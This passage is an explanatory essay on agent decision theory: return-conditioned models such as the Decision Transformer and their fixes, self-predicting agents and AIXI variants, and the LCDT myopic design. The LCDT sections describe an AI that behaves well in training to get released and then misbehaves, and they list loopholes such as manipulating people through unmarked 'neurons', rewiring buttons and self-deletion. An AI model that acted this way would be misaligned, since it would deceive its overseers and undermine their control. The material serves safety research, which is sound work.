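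In a conversation, the other two questions have a practical answer, because the software that runs the model can track who produced which words. Ortega and colleagues add that the model must then learn to treat every word in two ways, since the same word may come from the user in one conversation and from the model in another. They in effect treat a word and its intervened version as different symbols. A robot has no such record of whether someone pushed its arm unless its designers provide one. Ortega and colleagues note that the human motor system sends a copy of its commands to the senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

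### Asking for a win

The prize-seeking model misunderstood its own past act. A machine can also go wrong by asking which act goes with the result it wants.

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, an agent's return is its total reward over an episode. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from recorded episodes labelled with their returns. When a user asks for a high return, the model does what players usually did in episodes with that return.

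Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 episodes in which someone bought a ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100, and 1,000 in which someone took a safe 5. About ten of the buyers won. If we ask the model for a return of 100, it imitates what people did in the episodes that ended with 100. Everyone in those episodes bought a ticket, so the model buys one too, even though a ticket pays only 1 on average and the safe choice pays 5.

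The model does have some influence, since buying a ticket raises its chance of winning 100 from zero to 1%. But it chooses as if buying a ticket guaranteed a win, because it uses the probability of an action given the return instead of the average return given the action. Having the model buy a thousand tickets and comparing its winnings with the 100 it was asked for each time would make the mistake obvious.

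Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that the model goes wrong because selecting the winning episodes hides the losing ones. Every gamble in the remaining episodes pays off, which no way of playing could achieve in the real world. They demonstrate this with a game that offers a sure reward of 1 and two gambles, one of which yields 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded players chose at random, then two-thirds of the episodes that ended with a reward of exactly 1 came from the safe option and one-third from this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 imitates that mixture, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

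This weakness was easy to miss because early tests mostly used simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part and repeating a winning sequence of moves usually wins again. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that asking for a return finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data include expert play, and each return points to one best action.

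### Leaving chance events as they are

The fix is to ask only for things the agent's actions determine, and to leave chance events at their own probabilities. Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal if and only if learning that a player achieved it gives no further information about how the environment responded to the player's actions. The goal "bought a ticket" meets this condition, unlike "won 100".

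The ESPER method sorts recorded episodes into groups. The groups are meant to reveal how the player acted without helping a second network predict the environment's responses. Winning and losing tickets therefore end up in the same group, since only the draw distinguishes them. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average, so all the ticket episodes are labeled 1 and all the safe ones 5. If someone asks the model for the highest label, it takes the safe option.

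Paster and colleagues compared this with the Decision Transformer and with a method that estimates the value of each action directly. The highest possible average was 1 in both of the following games.

| Game | Asking for a return | ESPER | Estimating each action's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gambling game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A simplified version of the tile puzzle *2048* | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

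In the tile puzzle, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the model conditioned on a target return.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, use an example almost identical to the ticket, with a safe option of 10. Their model acts on a summary, z, of how an episode will go. Given the history and the current action, z must contain no further information about the next reward or the next state. Asking for a particular z can therefore change what the agent does, but not the probabilities of what follows each action. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's predicted return for each z then equals the average return it will actually get, as long as the recordings reflect the environment's true probabilities and training has found the exact optimum.

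Yang and colleagues tested their method on a slot machine with two arms. Suppose one arm pays 90% of the time but the recorded players pulled it only 10% of the time, while the other pays 10% of the time and they pulled it 90% of the time. Wins on each arm then make up 9% of all episodes. A model prompted to win copies the winning episodes, in which both arms are equally common, so it chooses between them at random and wins half the time. Yang and colleagues' method learned to pull the better arm. It also did better on a slippery grid when most of the recorded moves were random, where the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation. But unlike methods that estimate values, it couldn't combine pieces of several bad routes into a good one.

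*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a more favourable account of asking for success. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designers want. Someone who needs 100 by tonight and has no use for less is right to buy the ticket. The model goes wrong only because its designers ask for a rare jackpot when they want a high average.

Counting each episode as a success with a probability proportional to its return removes the mismatch in the ticket example. An episode that pays 100 always counts, and one that pays 5 counts 5% of the time. Ticket episodes then succeed 1% of the time and safe ones 5%, so a model conditioned on success takes the safe option five times out of six. This is better than the recorded players, who took it half the time, but worse than always taking it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows more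 generally that when success matches the objective, imitating successes improves on the recorded behaviour, but may improve it very little if actions have little influence. For example, if one action succeeds 52% of the time and another 50%, a model trained on players who chose evenly between them would choose the better one only 51% of the time.

The definition of success matters in training language models as well as in games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that two common ways of training these models on human preferences can be read as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. On that reading, a model could learn to imitate answers that people liked because of something it can't reproduce, such as a lucky guess.

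### Agents that predict their own actions

Asking a machine to succeed can also make it underestimate its influence. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, choosing a heart first wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model has learned from players who chose at random. A quarter of those who began with a diamond went on to win, compared with half of those who began with a heart. When the model is conditioned on winning, it therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it began with a diamond, it would also choose diamonds in the other two rounds, because every winner who began with a diamond did so. The model usually avoids the best opening because its estimates assume that its own later moves will be random, like those of the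 players it learned from.

A game-playing model can have more control over the result than it calculates, like a forecaster who moves the market while thinking she only describes it. To correct this error, it needs a record of its own play. If it is repeatedly trained on the games it won and prompted to win again, it improves each time.

| Rounds of training on its own wins | Chance of beginning with a diamond | Chance of winning |
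|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, for a win-or-lose goal in a finite environment, repeating this process leads to an optimal policy, provided that the original players sometimes tried every action. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The measured gap between how the model played and how it predicted it would play did not fall steadily, but this is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the gap eventually disappears.

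Other researchers have asked what an ideal agent would do if it predicted its own actions from the start. The usual model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But it treats itself as outside the environment, the way someone playing a video game is outside the game.

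In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that they call joint AIXI. It predicts actions and observations as a single sequence, so each action it takes is evidence about which program is producing the whole sequence. They describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory applied step by step.

Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. However, no program can produce these sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. The failure also depends on the agent's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which happens because some of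 the programs it considers stop producing output. If these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is still unknown whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter worry about hostile sequences of actions because joint AIXI isn't among the programs it considers, and so may never predict itself well. An earlier construction avoids this problem with a "reflective oracle", which lets the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power. Another design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment but assumes that the two are independent, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

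Meulemans and colleagues deliberately drop that assumption. They point out that agents may resemble each other because they come from the same base model or because they have independently found the same solution to a problem. Describing a universe with several similar agents also takes a shorter program than describing one in which every agent is different. They prove that an agent that favours simple universes will therefore always treat its own policy as some information about its environment, including other agents. Such an agent cooperates when it meets its twin.

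This seems to contradict Ortega and colleagues, who say that a machine should never take its own actions as evidence about what came before them. But the model in the prize game went wrong because it represented itself as an expert who knew where the prize was. If it had correctly represented itself as picking at random, it would have given "left" a probability of 0.5 wherever the prize was, and conditioning on its own output would not have moved its credence from 0.5. Retraining a model on its own games gives it this more accurate picture of itself, which is why retraining helped with the padlock. Treating actions as interventions protects a machine that has a wrong picture of itself, but is less necessary when the picture is accurate. If a machine with an accurate picture has a twin, treating its actions as interventions makes it ignore a real correlation. Causal and evidential decision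 theorists have long disagreed about whether to act on such a correlation, and accurate self-prediction doesn't settle the dispute.

### Calculating as if nobody will react

Douglas and colleagues mention that a designer might want to keep such mistakes, so that a powerful system would be wrong about what it can control. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a similar design, in which an agent calculates as if its actions couldn't influence any other agent, including its own later self. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory".

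LCDT is meant to prevent deception. An AI system with bad goals might behave well during training so that its developers would release it, and then misbehave. It could gain from this only by influencing what its overseers do. LCDT's designers doubted that anyone could define deception precisely enough to forbid it, so they tried to remove the incentive to deceive.

The agent needs a causal model in which someone has marked the points where agents make decisions. It then calculates as follows.

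1. It finds every causal path from its own action to a decision by another agent or by its later self.
2. It cuts the last link in each path, the one that enters the decision.
3. It assumes that the other agent responds to a fixed guess about what the LCDT agent will do, instead of to what it actually does.
4. It chooses the action with the best consequences in the altered model, as a causal decision theorist would.

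Suppose a robot wants someone to open a door. It gains 10 if the door opens and loses 1 if it asks. The person will open the door 95% of the time if asked and 5% of the time otherwise. If the robot uses ordinary causal decision theory, asking has an expected value of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and keeping quiet has an expected value of 0.5, so it asks. If it instead uses LCDT, with a fixed guess of 10% that it will ask, it calculates that the person will open the door with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, whether or not it asks. Asking then has an expected value of 0.4 and keeping quiet 1.4, so it keeps quiet. Anyone could show that 0.14 is wrong by making the robot ask on half its visits and counting how often the door opens.

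It may be misleading to say that the robot *believes* it has no influence. Defenders of LCDT say that the robot's model of the world can include the missing links, and that the robot can keep learning about them from experience. It cuts them only when it makes a decision. The robot could correctly predict that a person will open the door when another robot asks, and still not ask the person itself.

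The designers illustrate LCDT's intended benefit with a game in which an agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. If it misbehaves in training, an overseer stops it and it gets 1. If it behaves well, it moves on to deployment, where it gets 4 for misbehaving and nothing for behaving well to the end. With one stage of each, an agent that always misbehaves gets 1, but an agent that misbehaves 5/8 of the time gets 5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 4, or about 1.56, on average, because it sometimes behaves well in training and reaches deployment. The LCDT agent can't see this advantage, because the advantage depends on the overseer's response. As far as the agent can tell, its behaviour in training makes no difference, while misbehaving in deployment is worth 4. So it always misbehaves, and the developers find out during training, when they can still correct it.

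### Kites, buttons and disk space

The robot at the door shows the obvious drawback. A reader of the proposal added that if a person supplies the agent's rewards, every action looks equally good to the agent, so it can't be trained in the usual way to do anything useful. The designers concede that LCDT agents would be poor at working with people. They hoped instead to use the agents to simulate other systems, such as an idealised adviser who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies in turn. The agent doesn't need to influence such an adviser to predict what she would say.

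The protection also disappears if the agent's model marks agents incorrectly. If the model represents a person as a collection of neurons and doesn't mark the collection as an agent, LCDT leaves all the links in place, and the agent can plan to manipulate the neurons while calculating that it has no influence on people. The designers suggest teaching the agent to mark agents as people do, since people tend to see agency in too many things rather than too few.

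Another reader asked what happens when an action changes what other people are able to do. In the reader's example, a man is flying a kite and the agent considers burning it. The agent's rules require it to assume that the man's decisions will stay the same, so it must predict that he will go on moving the kite left or right even though the kite is gone. The reader thought this made the agent's model of the world incoherent. A third participant replied that the model would still produce a prediction, in which the man goes through the motions of flying a kite that no longer exists, but agreed that decisions based on such strange predictions might be bad. One defender of LCDT accepted the incoherence, arguing that it arises only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't affect what the agent learns.

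The same reader pointed out that the agent can change the consequences of a person's choice without influencing the choice itself. For example, it can predict which of two buttons someone will press and rewire them beforehand. LCDT allows this because the wires aren't agents. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it calculates that nobody will react. That makes the rewiring easier to catch, but someone still has to inspect the wires.

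More seriously, LCDT makes an agent indifferent to any harm it causes through other agents' decisions. It would accept an enormous loss of that kind for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its later self will make the same decisions anyway. A defender replied that LCDT is meant to make agents honest, not well behaved, and that developers would see the deletion in training and correct it. This division of labour is reasonable if correction works. The reader doubted that it would, since almost any goal gives such an agent some reason to do things that harm people, and developers would have to find and remove each of these reasons.

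The agent can also make long-term plans if they don't depend on influencing anyone. It might take the first step towards building a factory if its fixed guess is that its later self will probably take the second, but it won't begin if the guess is that its later self will do nothing. The designers admit that they don't know how to choose this guess, although the choice makes no difference in most of their test problems.

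The hardest objection is that LCDT may not work for its intended use, simulating an adviser. To simulate her accurately, the agent may need to build something inside itself that reasons as she does, and that would presumably count as an agent. LCDT would then make it calculate that it can't influence that part of its own simulation, so it couldn't sensibly adjust the part to make it more accurate. A defender called this a real concern and hoped the agent could simulate her without running an agent. The reader answered that anything that gave the same outputs as the adviser would behave like an agent, however its parts were labelled.
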